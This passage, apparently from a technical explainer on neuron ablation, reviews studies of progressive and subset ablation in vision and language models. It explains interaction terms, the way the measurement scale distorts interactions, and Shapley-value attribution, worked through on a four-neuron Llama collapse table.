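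Networks trained on shuffled labels are an unusual case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of identical design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best lost less accuracy as neurons were removed than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with different training settings, the area under the accuracy curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. This suggested that progressive ablation could help to choose between networks without setting aside test data, though the researchers acknowledged that they had shown this only on simple datasets.

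These averages measure how much a network depends on its units overall. They do not show whether that dependence is spread evenly or concentrated in a few units, because one essential neuron and six equal ones have the same average curve.

Dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction of neurons at each step, can flatten the ablation curve. Morcos and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks with 10, 20 or 30 percent dropout. All of them lost little accuracy until the proportion of ablated units reached the proportion dropped in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels declined much faster than the others. The proposed explanation is that a memorising network can withstand dropout by storing the same information in several places, but training encourages only as many copies as that level of dropout requires. A long flat stretch can therefore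 reflect the dropout used in training more than how the network represents its task.

### Are selective units more important?

The same paper also examined whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. The selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation for its favourite class, a, with its mean activation across all the other classes, b:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

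A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in loss from removing that unit alone. The rank correlation was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing a more selective unit tended to raise the loss less.

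In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) used progressive ablation instead of leave-one-out ablation because most networks contain redundancy. They trained fully connected networks on images of digits, images of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged each result over 50 networks, or 35 for CIFAR-10. They ranked the neurons in several ways, including by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class of the image.

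They first ranked all the neurons of the digit networks together and removed those with the least information about the class. This did more damage than removing neurons at random, slightly more in one version of the network and much more in the version trained with dropout. This agreed with the earlier result, since informative neurons did not seem to be the important ones. Then they ranked and removed neurons within one layer at a time. In networks of ReLU neurons, removing the least informative neurons now generally did less damage than random removal, and removing the most informative did more.

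A small invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.1 | 5 |
| 2 | First | 0.2 | 6 |
| 3 | Second | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | Second | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across all four neurons, the two most informative matter least, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that individually revealed little about the class but that the second layer needed. Second-layer neurons revealed more about the class, but many were redundant. Removing neurons from least to most informative across the whole network therefore eliminated almost all of the first layer before reaching the second. Amjad and colleagues concluded that researchers should not compare these scores across layers.

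The reversal was weak in networks whose neurons use the logistic function instead of ReLU, and in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Ranking neurons individually also works poorly when they are informative only together. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and the right answer is "yes" when exactly one is on. If all four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone carries any information about the answer. A ranking by individual information would put both at the bottom, although setting either to 0 reduces accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

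Removing neurons from both ends of the ranking also showed that two layers of the CIFAR-10 network were organised differently. In the third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth, classification was destroyed only after about 250 of the 500 neurons were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough to preserve full performance. The gap between 250 and 100 is good evidence of redundancy, and removing neurons from only one end of the ranking would not have revealed it.

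In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) described the disagreement as one between single-unit ablation, which made selectivity look unimportant or harmful, and cumulative ablation, which made it look mildly useful. They attributed the difference to redundancy across units.

Redundancy probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Both of the conflicting results in the paper by Amjad and colleagues came from progressive ablation, and switching from whole-network to layer-by-layer ranking reversed the conclusion. Separating the layers isn't a complete explanation either, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated their correlations layer by layer, and found a negative relation in the early layers and none in the later ones. However, their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which is one of the conditions under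 which the later study found only a weak relation. No experiment in these papers varies one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out a limit of both kinds of ablation. A trained network learned its task with all its neurons present, so removing its selective neurons can show whether it relies on them, but not whether it had to develop them. To test this, they had trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. These networks largely managed without selectivity, and some performed better.

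### A curve that goes up and down

Damage does not have to increase with every removal. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, looked for neurons in the language model GPT-2 Medium that respond differently to Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to an imitation written by GPT-4. He then ablated up to 50 of the selected neurons in layer 21 and scored the prose that the model generated. The score for the intact model was 0.793. The scores in between follow from the percentage changes he reports:

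| Neurons ablated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style score | 0.793 | 0.687 | 0.793 | 0.730 | 0.879 | 0.904 | 0.997 |

Enkhbayar concluded that neurons which respond to literary text may interfere with producing it. The experiment is too weak to support this. It used three prompts, all from *Bartleby*, and the model chose words partly at random, so a second run would produce different text and a different score. The paper reports no repeated runs for the curve and no comparison with random neurons, so the drop after one removal and the full recovery after two could easily be noise. The score combined short words, sentence length and the number of commas, and a model could do well on all of these while writing badly. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the largest difference in a neuron's response, with 1.4 standard deviations in the text and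 3.12 in a table.

The interpretation also relies on a faulty extrapolation. The first removal lowered the score by 13.4 percent, so Enkhbayar calculated that 50 removals should lower it by 670 percent, and took the much smaller change as a sign that other neurons compensate. But he had no reason to expect 50 different neurons to each have the same effect as the first. And although compensation can reduce damage, it does not explain why the score rose above that of the intact model.

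Performance can rise during progressive ablation without there being an error. *Quantitative Performance Assessment of CNN Units via Topological Entropy Calculation* (2021) found that progressively removing units from an image classifier could greatly improve its accuracy on a single class. The network may not have improved overall, though. If the removals made it answer "cat" more often, it would recognise more cats but also mislabel more images of other things.

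### Collapse in vision-language models

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for the point at which models that describe images stop producing meaningful text. They tested two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, on pictures of ten kinds of object. For each kind, they used 300 images to rank the neurons and another 100 to measure the damage. They ablated neurons from the top of the ranking and tracked perplexity and a CLIP score, in which a separate network rates how well a text matches an image.

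LLaVA collapsed after Lu and colleagues removed five neurons from the feed-forward layers of its language component. Removing the same five caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object, while removing equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect. InstructBLIP collapsed after between 1,200 and 10,600 removals, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues describe 1,200 neurons as a minute fraction of the model's parameters, but each neuron has thousands of parameters. Those 1,200 are about 0.3 percent of the feed-forward neurons in its language component.

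Over the first four removals, LLaVA's CLIP score on images of cars fell gradually from 31 to 21, while perplexity hardly changed. At the fifth, perplexity jumped from single figures into the thousands and the model stopped producing words. A researcher who tracked only perplexity would have missed the earlier damage. Removing neurons from the parts of the models that process images lowered the CLIP score without any comparable jump in perplexity, so using both measures also helped to distinguish failures of vision from failures of language.

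The thresholds are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues counted a model as collapsed only if its perplexity rose at least tenfold in a single step and its CLIP score was 22 or below. A tenfold rise spread evenly over ten steps would be 26 percent per step and would not count as collapse. They removed neurons from LLaVA one at a time and from InstructBLIP in steps of 100. They also ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation and gradient together. A poor ranking makes a model look robust because it removes the critical neurons late. The difference between five neurons for LLaVA and 1,200 for InstructBLIP may therefore come partly from the method as well as from the models.

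Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the five neurons may not be the smallest set that causes collapse. The curve shows that removing all five is enough, but it would look the same if removing the fifth neuron alone, or with only one of the other four, were enough to cause the jump in perplexity. Distinguishing these possibilities requires ablating the smaller subsets, which *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* did for groups of four critical neurons in two Llama models.

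## Why single-neuron effects do not add up

If each neuron in a group made its own separate contribution, a researcher could measure the neurons one at a time and add up the results. Such a group is additive, which means that for every subset S the damage equals the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects:

d(S) = Σ d({i}), summed over the neurons i in S

Groups of neurons rarely meet this condition, because the rest of a network does more than add. Suppose two neurons have activations A = 2 and B = 1 and send a total of 3A + B = 7 to the next layer. The table shows the damage from setting one or both to 0, for different operations the next layer might apply to the total.

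| Output | Intact | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A + B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| min(5, 3A + B) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | +1 |
| ReLU(3A + B − 4) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The neurons are the same in every row, but only the first row is additive. In the second, the output is capped at 5, so removing B does not change it as long as A is working. In the third, the output is zero unless the total exceeds 4, so once A is gone, removing B has no further effect.

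### The interaction between two neurons

The last column is the pairwise interaction, which is the part of the pair's damage that the two single effects leave unexplained:

I({i, j}) = d({i, j}) − d({i}) − d({j})

Within the pair, the interaction also equals i's last-removal effect minus its leave-one-out effect. An interaction of +1 therefore means that removing either neuron has an effect 1 point larger when the other is already missing.

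Two neurons that back each other up have a positive interaction, because removing both does more damage than the sum of the single effects. The pairs that Meyes and colleagues found in their digit network had this kind of interaction. If the behaviour needs both neurons, removing either one is enough to break it. Adding the two single effects then counts the same damage twice, so the pair's damage is less than their sum and the interaction is negative. The same happens when one neuron works only by feeding the other, since removing either one breaks the path between them and the output.

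The sign of the interaction describes how the damage combines, but different mechanisms can produce the same sign. For example, a positive interaction can occur because two neurons normally have the same function, or because of self-repair after the first neuron is removed.

### Larger groups

With three neurons, a researcher subtracts everything that the single neurons and the pairs already explain. What remains is the third-order interaction:

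I({i, j, k}) = d({i, j, k}) − d({i, j}) − d({i, k}) − d({j, k}) + d({i}) + d({j}) + d({k})

The single effects have a plus sign because each neuron belongs to two of the three pairs. Subtracting the damage from all three pairs removes each single effect twice, so each must be added back once.

The pattern continues for larger sets and goes by the name of inclusion and exclusion. Start with the damage from the whole set, subtract the damage from every subset that is one neuron smaller, add the damage from every subset that is two neurons smaller, and keep alternating. In symbols, where |S| is the number of neurons in S:

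I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) d(T), summed over all subsets T of S

For a single neuron, the interaction is its leave-one-out effect. The interactions of all the subsets of S add up to d(S), so they divide the damage into parts due to single neurons, pairs, triplets and so on. If the group is additive, the parts due to pairs and larger subsets are all zero.

A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Ablating each one separately takes 15 ablations for four neurons, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty, so complete tables of results exist only for small groups.

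The signs become harder to read as groups grow. The table compares three groups of three neurons, each of which does 1 point of damage when all its neurons are off:

| Group | Each single effect | Each pairwise interaction | Third-order interaction | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal additive shares | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full backups | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jointly required | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

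The third-order interaction is +1 both for backups and for jointly required neurons, although the two groups are opposites. For jointly required neurons, the sign alternates as the set grows. The interactions can also be much larger than the damage. If a majority vote over six neurons fails once three are removed, each set of three has an interaction of 1, each set of four −3, each set of five 6, and the whole group −10. Summed over all the sets, these give the total damage of 1, but each is hard to interpret alone.

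Comparing d(G) with the sum of the single effects is usually more informative. In the table, that sum is 0 for the backups and 3 for the jointly required neurons. But this comparison can fail in a mixed group. Suppose A and B are backups for one point of performance, while C and D are jointly required for another. The single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which sum to 2, and ablating all four neurons also does 2 points of damage. The group looks additive even though neither pair is, because its positive and negative interactions cancel out.

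### "Synergy" and "cooperation" can mean either sign

Researchers sometimes call a positive interaction synergy or cooperation, because removing the neurons together does more damage than the separate removals combined. In everyday use, however, neurons that cooperate do something together that none could do alone. Those neurons are all required, so their pairwise interaction in damage is negative.

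The sign of the interaction also depends on whether a study measures the damage from removing neurons or the performance from adding them. If neurons A and B are full backups for each other, the score is 1 when either or both work and 0 when neither does. Subtracting the two individual effects from the joint effect gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for performance and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for damage. Calling two neurons "synergistic" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher gives the formula or, better, the damage from each subset.

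### Fifteen ablations of four neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports a complete set of subset ablations for two language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers were looking for the smallest set of neurons whose removal severely damages a model. They added random noise to the model's numerical representation of a 30-token Wikipedia passage, repeated this 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average. Then they set neurons to zero from the top of the ranking, one more at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took four neurons in each model.

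The table below gives their perplexities for the 1B model, whose intact perplexity is 17.9204. Damage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of ablated to intact perplexity, which equals the rise in average loss per token. Ablating neuron 0 gives ln(18.4835 / 17.9204) = ln(1.0314) = 0.031. Ablating all four gives ln(1,585,570.7 / 17.9204) = ln(88,479) = 11.391. The interactions are calculated from unrounded values.

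| Neurons ablated | Perplexity | d(S) | I(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.48 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 18.31 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 18.42 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 18.12 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0, 1 | 19.57 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| 0, 2 | 19.68 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| 0, 3 | 19.19 | 0.069 | 0.027 |
| 1, 2 | 19.39 | 0.079 | 0.030 |
| 1, 3 | 18.98 | 0.057 | 0.025 |
| 2, 3 | 19.08 | 0.063 | 0.024 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 24.85 | 0.327 | 0.146 |
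| 0, 1, 3 | 23.83 | 0.285 | 0.134 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 23.46 | 0.269 | 0.113 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 22.69 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1,585,571 | 11.391 | 10.632 |

The four leave-one-out effects sum to 0.031 + 0.021 + 0.027 + 0.011, or about 0.09. Ablating the whole group does about 126 times as much damage.

The last-removal effects, in contrast, add up to too much. For neuron 0, the effect is the damage from removing all four neurons minus the damage from removing the other three, 11.391 − 0.236 = 11.15. The corresponding values for neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 11.12, 11.11 and 11.06. The four effects sum to about 44.4, nearly four times the damage from removing all four neurons. Each neuron appears responsible for almost all the damage if the researcher removes it last, but almost none if it is removed first. Shapley values are one way to divide the damage among the neurons without choosing between these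 two results.

To find the fourth-order interaction, take the damage from the whole group, subtract the four triplets, add the six pairs and subtract the four single neurons:

11.391 − 1.117 + 0.449 − 0.091 = 10.632

This interaction makes up 93 percent of the total damage. The single effects account for 0.8 percent, the pairwise interactions for 1.6 percent and the third-order interactions for 4.3 percent. Someone who tested every neuron, pair and triplet would still not foresee the collapse.

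The logarithm matters because adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity. If four neurons each added exactly 1 to the loss of a model with a perplexity of 10, removing any one would raise perplexity by 17, and removing all four would raise it by 536, far more than 4 × 17. Judged by raw perplexity, the neurons would seem to interact strongly, even though their effects on the loss simply add up. In the Llama model, the interaction remains after taking the logarithm.

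The 3B model shows a similar pattern, with some irregularities. Its four single effects sum to 0.033, while ablating the whole group causes damage of 10.26, including 8.9 from the fourth-order interaction. Ablating neuron 3 alone slightly lowers perplexity, from 13.47 to 13.44, so by the leave-one-out test the model is better without it. But ablating neuron 3 when the other three are already off destroys the model's performance.

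### How general is the collapse?

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports that all 21 models tested collapsed suddenly during ablation. The models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen families. Ablating three neurons was enough to cause the collapse in several of them, including Qwen2.5-72B. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found the same three neurons with 16 different passages in five languages. Recalculating at higher numerical precision made almost no difference in three small models, which is evidence against rounding error as the cause.

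The collapses varied in severity, however. In Gemma-7B, perplexity rose from about 10 to more than 10²¹. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 45 neurons raised it from 7.4 to 101, just past the tenfold threshold. Even removing 1,000 neurons from that model did not produce a hundredfold rise.

The search procedure also guarantees part of the shape, because it stops at the first neuron that pushes perplexity past the threshold. Every set it finds therefore ends with a neuron that seems to trigger the collapse. The procedure doesn't guarantee a jump as large as the one in most of the models. Some neurons in the set may also be unnecessary, as with the five neurons in LLaVA.

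For the two small Llama models, the subset tables show that none of the four neurons is superfluous, because removing only three of them never causes a collapse. The researchers conclude that their method "accurately identifies the minimal neuron set", which is correct in the sense that no neuron can be left out of the set. A smaller set might still exist among combinations of neurons that the search never tested. The paper gives no comparable table for the other 19 models, including the one that needed 45 removals.

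The researchers also tested three models with about 70 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions. After the ablation, all three scored exactly zero on all seven. Together, these results confirm a single finding, that the models could no longer produce language. They do not show what the neurons do for reasoning or knowledge in particular. One of the tests is multiple choice with four options, where guessing would score about 25 percent, so a zero means the model stopped giving recognisable answers. The programming test checked only whether a response contained anything that looked like code, and one of the mathematics tests checked for signs of step-by-step reasoning instead of correct answers. Several of the tests also automatically failed incoherent responses. The two Llama-based models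 answered simple questions with strings of slashes, which would fail any test.

Llama 3 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so a model that had lost all its information and gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The ablated 1B model's perplexity is twelve times higher, so it must be giving very low probabilities to the right tokens and favouring wrong ones.

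### Cooperative neurons or backups?

The researchers interpret the subset results as a "cooperative dependency". They suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron's function depends critically on inputs from the others. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes the neurons as a "highly interdependent computational unit" in its slides for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

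If each neuron worked only when the others were present, removing any one would disable the rest. The four single effects in the table would then each be close to 11.39 and sum to about 45.6, and the last-removal effects would be close to zero. The measurements are almost exactly the reverse. Perplexity is 22.69 with only neuron 0 left and 24.85 with only neuron 3 left. Any one of the four alone prevents at least 97 percent of the damage.

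These neurons back each other up, so "interdependent" is the wrong word for them. The paper partly acknowledges this when it adds that the remaining neurons can compensate for a missing one, which fits the table but not the claim that each neuron depends on the rest. The paper is also right that removing any smaller subset doesn't cause collapse, as one would expect if any single remaining neuron is enough to prevent it.

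The remaining neurons compensate only partly for the ones removed. On average, the first removal adds 0.02 to the loss, the second 0.05, the third 0.20 and the fourth 11.11. The increases grow even before the collapse at the fourth removal, so each removal leaves less capacity to compensate for the next. The remaining neurons are also less interchangeable in the 3B model. Perplexity rises from 13.5 to 15.4 with only neuron 1 left, but to 30.2 with only neuron 0 left. The paper calls this mild degradation, but it is mild only in comparison with a perplexity of 386,563.

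### What did the researchers ablate?

Before treating the table as evidence about neurons, it helps to know what the paper counts as one. In the feed-forward layers of these models, two matrices called the up-projection and the gate-projection each produce one number for every hidden unit. The hidden unit's activation is the product of the first number and a nonlinear function of the second. A third matrix, the down-projection, then combines all the hidden units into a shorter list of numbers, which the layer adds to the model's running representation of the text:

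representation → up- and gate-projections → hidden units → down-projection → representation

A neuron usually means one of the hidden units in the middle of an MLP. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* locates most of its critical neurons in "MLP down_proj components", which could mean either the hidden units that enter the down-projection or its outputs. The paper identifies each neuron only by layer and index, which leaves this unclear. But it ranks the up-, gate- and down-projections separately and describes the down-projection as returning information to the embedding space, which suggests that the ablated units are outputs.

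The reported totals are hard to reconcile. The paper reports more than 1.1 billion neurons for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the model's feed-forward layers have only about 2.4 million hidden units. The slides describe the proportion ablated, roughly 10⁻⁸, as a share of the parameters, but three out of 72 billion would be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

The table's meaning depends on whether the ablated units are down-projection outputs or hidden units. Each output is a weighted sum of all the hidden units in its layer. Setting one output to zero removes one coordinate of the combined contribution of thousands of neurons, while setting one hidden unit to zero removes that neuron's contribution to every coordinate.

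A group of critical outputs may even depend mainly on one hidden neuron. Apple's *The Super Weight* lists individual weights that have an unusually large influence in the down-projections of common language models, and identifies each by the output it feeds and the hidden unit it comes from. In layer 2 of Phi-3-mini, three of the listed weights connect hidden unit 808 to outputs 525, 1113 and 1693. A researcher who ablated those outputs one at a time might find that each can substitute for the others, and take this as a group effect. Ablating hidden unit 808 would remove its input to all three at once and show that the group effect came from a single neuron.

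The reported tests don't establish whether the four Llama units share a source in this way. Masking the ten highest-ranked units in the up- or gate-projection of the 1B model raised perplexity to only 73.6, which counts against a shared source, because ablating a hidden unit that fed all four critical outputs should have raised it far more. But the ten may not have included such a unit. The same figures appear in the paper's appendix under a caption describing random masking of the gate-projection, so it isn't clear which experiment produced them. The subset table is good evidence of backup among the ablated units, but much weaker evidence of how the function is distributed across hidden neurons.

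### Interactions that come from the scale

Additive contributions can look redundant if a researcher measures only accuracy, and measuring probability or loss can have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a logit 2.5 higher than the wrong one, and four neurons each contribute 1 logit to that difference. Removing any one neuron lowers the difference by exactly 1, and removing all four lowers it by 4.

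The probability of the right answer is σ(lead), where σ is the logistic function:

| Neurons removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in logits | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability | 0.924 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.182 |

Removing one neuron reduces the probability by 0.107, so the four single effects sum to 0.43, but removing all four reduces it by 0.74. The difference arises because the probability curve is flatter near 1 than in the middle, so the first removal reduces the probability less than the second. A researcher who looked only at probabilities would find a positive interaction and might wrongly conclude that the neurons back one another up.

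On a prompt where the model is less confident, the sign can reverse. If the initial lead is only 0.5 logits, one removal reduces the probability from 0.622 to 0.378, and the single effects sum to 0.98. Removing all four reduces it by only 0.59, because the probability cannot fall below zero. The same four additive neurons now look jointly required. The next table compares four measures for both prompts:

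| Measure | Lead of 2.5: sum of single effects | Lead of 2.5: joint damage | Lead of 0.5: sum of single effects | Lead of 0.5: joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Loss | 0.49 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 3.06 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

On the less confident prompt, the neurons look jointly required if we measure probability, but look like backups if we measure loss. Loss always makes neurons look more like backups in this kind of example, because each one-logit drop raises the loss by more as the right answer falls further behind. Switching from probability to loss therefore doesn't solve the problem. Only the logit difference shows that the neurons do not interact.

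This raises the possibility that four additive contributions produced the collapse in the Llama table, where damage is measured as a rise in loss. In a simplified case with one right answer and one nonsense answer, the right answer would need an initial lead of nearly 39 logits, with each neuron supplying about 12.5, to match the average damage after three and four removals. Removing two neurons would then leave a lead of more than 13 logits and raise the loss by about 0.000001, but the average rise in the table is 0.075. Averaging over many tokens with different leads could explain some of that gap, but contributions this large would be remarkable, so the loss scale is probably not the main cause of the interaction. A table of logit differences for the same 15 ablations would test this more directly.

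Accuracy is a better measure than the logit difference for finding out how many neurons a model can lose before it gives wrong answers. An interaction in accuracy is then a real feature of the model's reliability, but it provides little evidence about how the neurons combine inside the network.

### Interactions inside language models

Some interactions remain when the measure is a logit. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, changed individual activations in Llama 3.2 3B to make it translate English words into French without instructions or examples. They added to each activation instead of replacing it, so they measured how neurons can produce a behaviour, not the damage from losing them. Their neurons were single coordinates of attention-head outputs, not feed-forward hidden units.

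They estimated the effect of every such neuron from its gradient, which assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect. Then they sampled neurons from the 16 with the highest estimates, varied the strength of the intervention, and recorded the logit of the correct French word, averaged over 100 prompts. The logit did not change linearly with the strength, and some neurons with a high positive estimate lowered it.

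They also changed neurons in pairs, taking the two from different layers. The two neurons had different best strengths, and their effects interacted. The curved relation between logits and probabilities cannot explain the interaction, because they measured the logit directly. However, they did not subtract the logit of a competing answer, so some of the changes might have raised or lowered the logits of many words at once. The experiment shows that interactions occur among influential neurons in one model on one task, but not how common they are.

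Ernst and colleagues give a small example of how two interventions can interact. A network sends a number x along two routes and multiplies the results, so its output is x². One intervention adds δ₁ to x before the routes divide, and another adds δ₂ on one route only. Separately, the first changes the output by 2xδ₁ + δ₁² and the second changes it by xδ₂. Together, they change it by the sum of those effects plus δ₁δ₂.

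With x = 3 and both interventions set to −1, the intact output is 9. The first intervention alone reduces it by 5, to 4, and the second alone reduces it by 3, to 6. Together they reduce it by 7, to 2, whereas the separate reductions sum to 8. The interaction, measured as damage, is therefore 7 − 8 = −1, as expected for a product, where reducing one factor shrinks the effect of reducing the other. Attention also multiplies activations, so it can create interactions between them. Nonlinear activation functions can create interactions between neurons in successive layers.

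The researchers used this reasoning to improve their choice of neurons. They repeatedly re-estimated the effects with the current changes in place, adjusting the set of neurons and their strengths each time. They compared this method with estimating the effects only once, using 64 neurons on 12 tasks in three models. Average accuracy for each model and type of task was between 0.53 and 0.74 with a single round of estimates, and between 0.86 and 0.98 after repeated adjustment. A substantial share of the neurons chosen by repeated adjustment had not been among the top candidates in the single round. Interactions probably account for some of the improvement, but the comparison does not isolate them, because repeated adjustment also gave each neuron its own strength, while the single-round method scaled them all by the same factor.

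## Dividing a joint effect among the neurons

In a progressive ablation, the damage added by each removal always sums to the damage from removing the whole group, but the amount each neuron adds depends on when it is removed. The Shapley value eliminates this dependence by averaging the damage a neuron adds over every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a coalition's earnings among its members.

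In the earlier group, A and B are backups for 6 points of performance, and C independently contributes 2. The three neurons can be removed in six orders. Removing A lowers performance by 0 points in the three orders where it goes before B and by 6 in the three where it goes after, so its Shapley value, the average over all six, is 3. B's is also 3, and C's is 2. The shares sum to 8, the damage from removing all three neurons.

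For a group G of n neurons, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [d(S ∪ {i}) − d(S)], summed over all subsets S of G that do not contain i

The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the neurons in S come before i. The second is the extra damage from ablating i when those neurons are already off. Many papers add neurons to an empty network instead of removing them from a full one. This gives the same shares, because adding neurons in one order retraces their removal in the reverse order.

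Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four properties that only the Shapley value combines:

- The shares sum to the damage from the whole group.
- Two neurons get equal shares if they always do the same extra damage, whichever others are off.
- A neuron that never adds any damage gets a share of zero.
- If a measure is the sum of two other measures, each neuron's share is the sum of its shares on those two.

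The last property, called additivity, applies to measures rather than neurons, and it holds however strongly the neurons interact. If the measure is an average over prompts, as loss is, a researcher can calculate each neuron's share on each prompt and then average the shares.

The first property also gives a check on the arithmetic. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) works through an example with a layer of three units. Accuracy is 90 percent with all three units and 10 percent with none. The first unit contributes between 5 and 45 points depending on the order, and 25 on average. The paper gives the other two shares as 25 and 30.3, but the three shares must sum to 80, so the last should be 30.

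### The shares of the four Llama neurons

The subset table in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* has all the data needed to calculate exact Shapley values for the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Damage is again measured as the rise in loss, and the next table shows how much each unit adds to it on average when ablated first, second, third or fourth. All four positions are equally likely, so a unit's Shapley value is the mean of its row.

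| Neuron | Removed first (leave-one-out) | Removed second | Removed third | Removed last (last-removal) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.227 | 11.15 | 2.87 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.052 | 0.208 | 11.12 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.206 | 11.11 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.177 | 11.06 | 2.82 |

The shares sum to the group's damage of 11.39, but no single removal adds close to 2.87 in any order. In every order, the first three neurons removed each add 0.25 or less, and the fourth adds more than 11. Neuron 0 gets its share because it is removed last in a quarter of the orders.

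The three numbers for neuron 0 measure different things. Removing it alone causes 0.031 of damage, which is the relevant figure for deciding whether to prune it. Removing it after the other three adds 11.15. Its Shapley value, 2.87, is its share of the group's damage, counting every removal order equally. This is also the damage it adds, on average, when the four are removed in random order.

The four shares are almost equal, although the leave-one-out effects differ nearly threefold, because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the neurons involved. Neuron 0 receives its single effect (0.031), half of each of its pairwise interactions (0.049 in total), a third of each of its third-order interactions (0.131 in total) and a quarter of the fourth-order interaction (2.658). That quarter makes up 93 percent of its share, and every other neuron receives the same 2.658. The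 near-equality therefore mostly reflects the size of one interaction and is weak evidence that the neurons are alike in other respects.

### Estimating shares from a sample of orders

An exact calculation requires ablating all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets of n neurons. Adamczewski and colleagues estimate that a layer of 64 channels would take 10⁸⁹ operations, which is roughly the number of orders in which the channels can be ablated. Many of these orders pass through the same subsets, so 2⁶⁴ measurements (about 2 × 10¹⁹) would be enough, but that is still far too many.

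Researchers therefore estimate the shares by running progressive ablation in many random orders. Each run gives one sample of every neuron's step, and the average of a neuron's steps approaches its Shapley value as the number of runs grows. The estimated shares always sum to d(G) because the steps in each run do.

The number of orders needed depends on how much the steps vary. In an additive group they don't vary, so a single order gives the exact answer. In the Llama group, neuron 0's step is either about 11 or close to 0, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The standard error would be about 0.48 after 100 random orders. After 10,000 it would be about 0.05, which is still as large as the gap between the highest and lowest shares. Ablating all 15 subsets of the four neurons takes much less computation. Some other networks need fewer orders. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication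 in brain networks* used 1,000 orders per target region in simulated brain networks, and the results had a correlation of 1 with those from 10,000 orders.

Using only some subset sizes also saves computation, but the shares then no longer have to sum to the damage from ablating the whole group. Adamczewski and colleagues point out that leave-one-out ablation is the extreme case, because it uses only networks with a single unit missing.

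### Neuron Shapley and the top 30 filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated shares for all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each filter is a whole channel rather than a single neuron, and they ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images.

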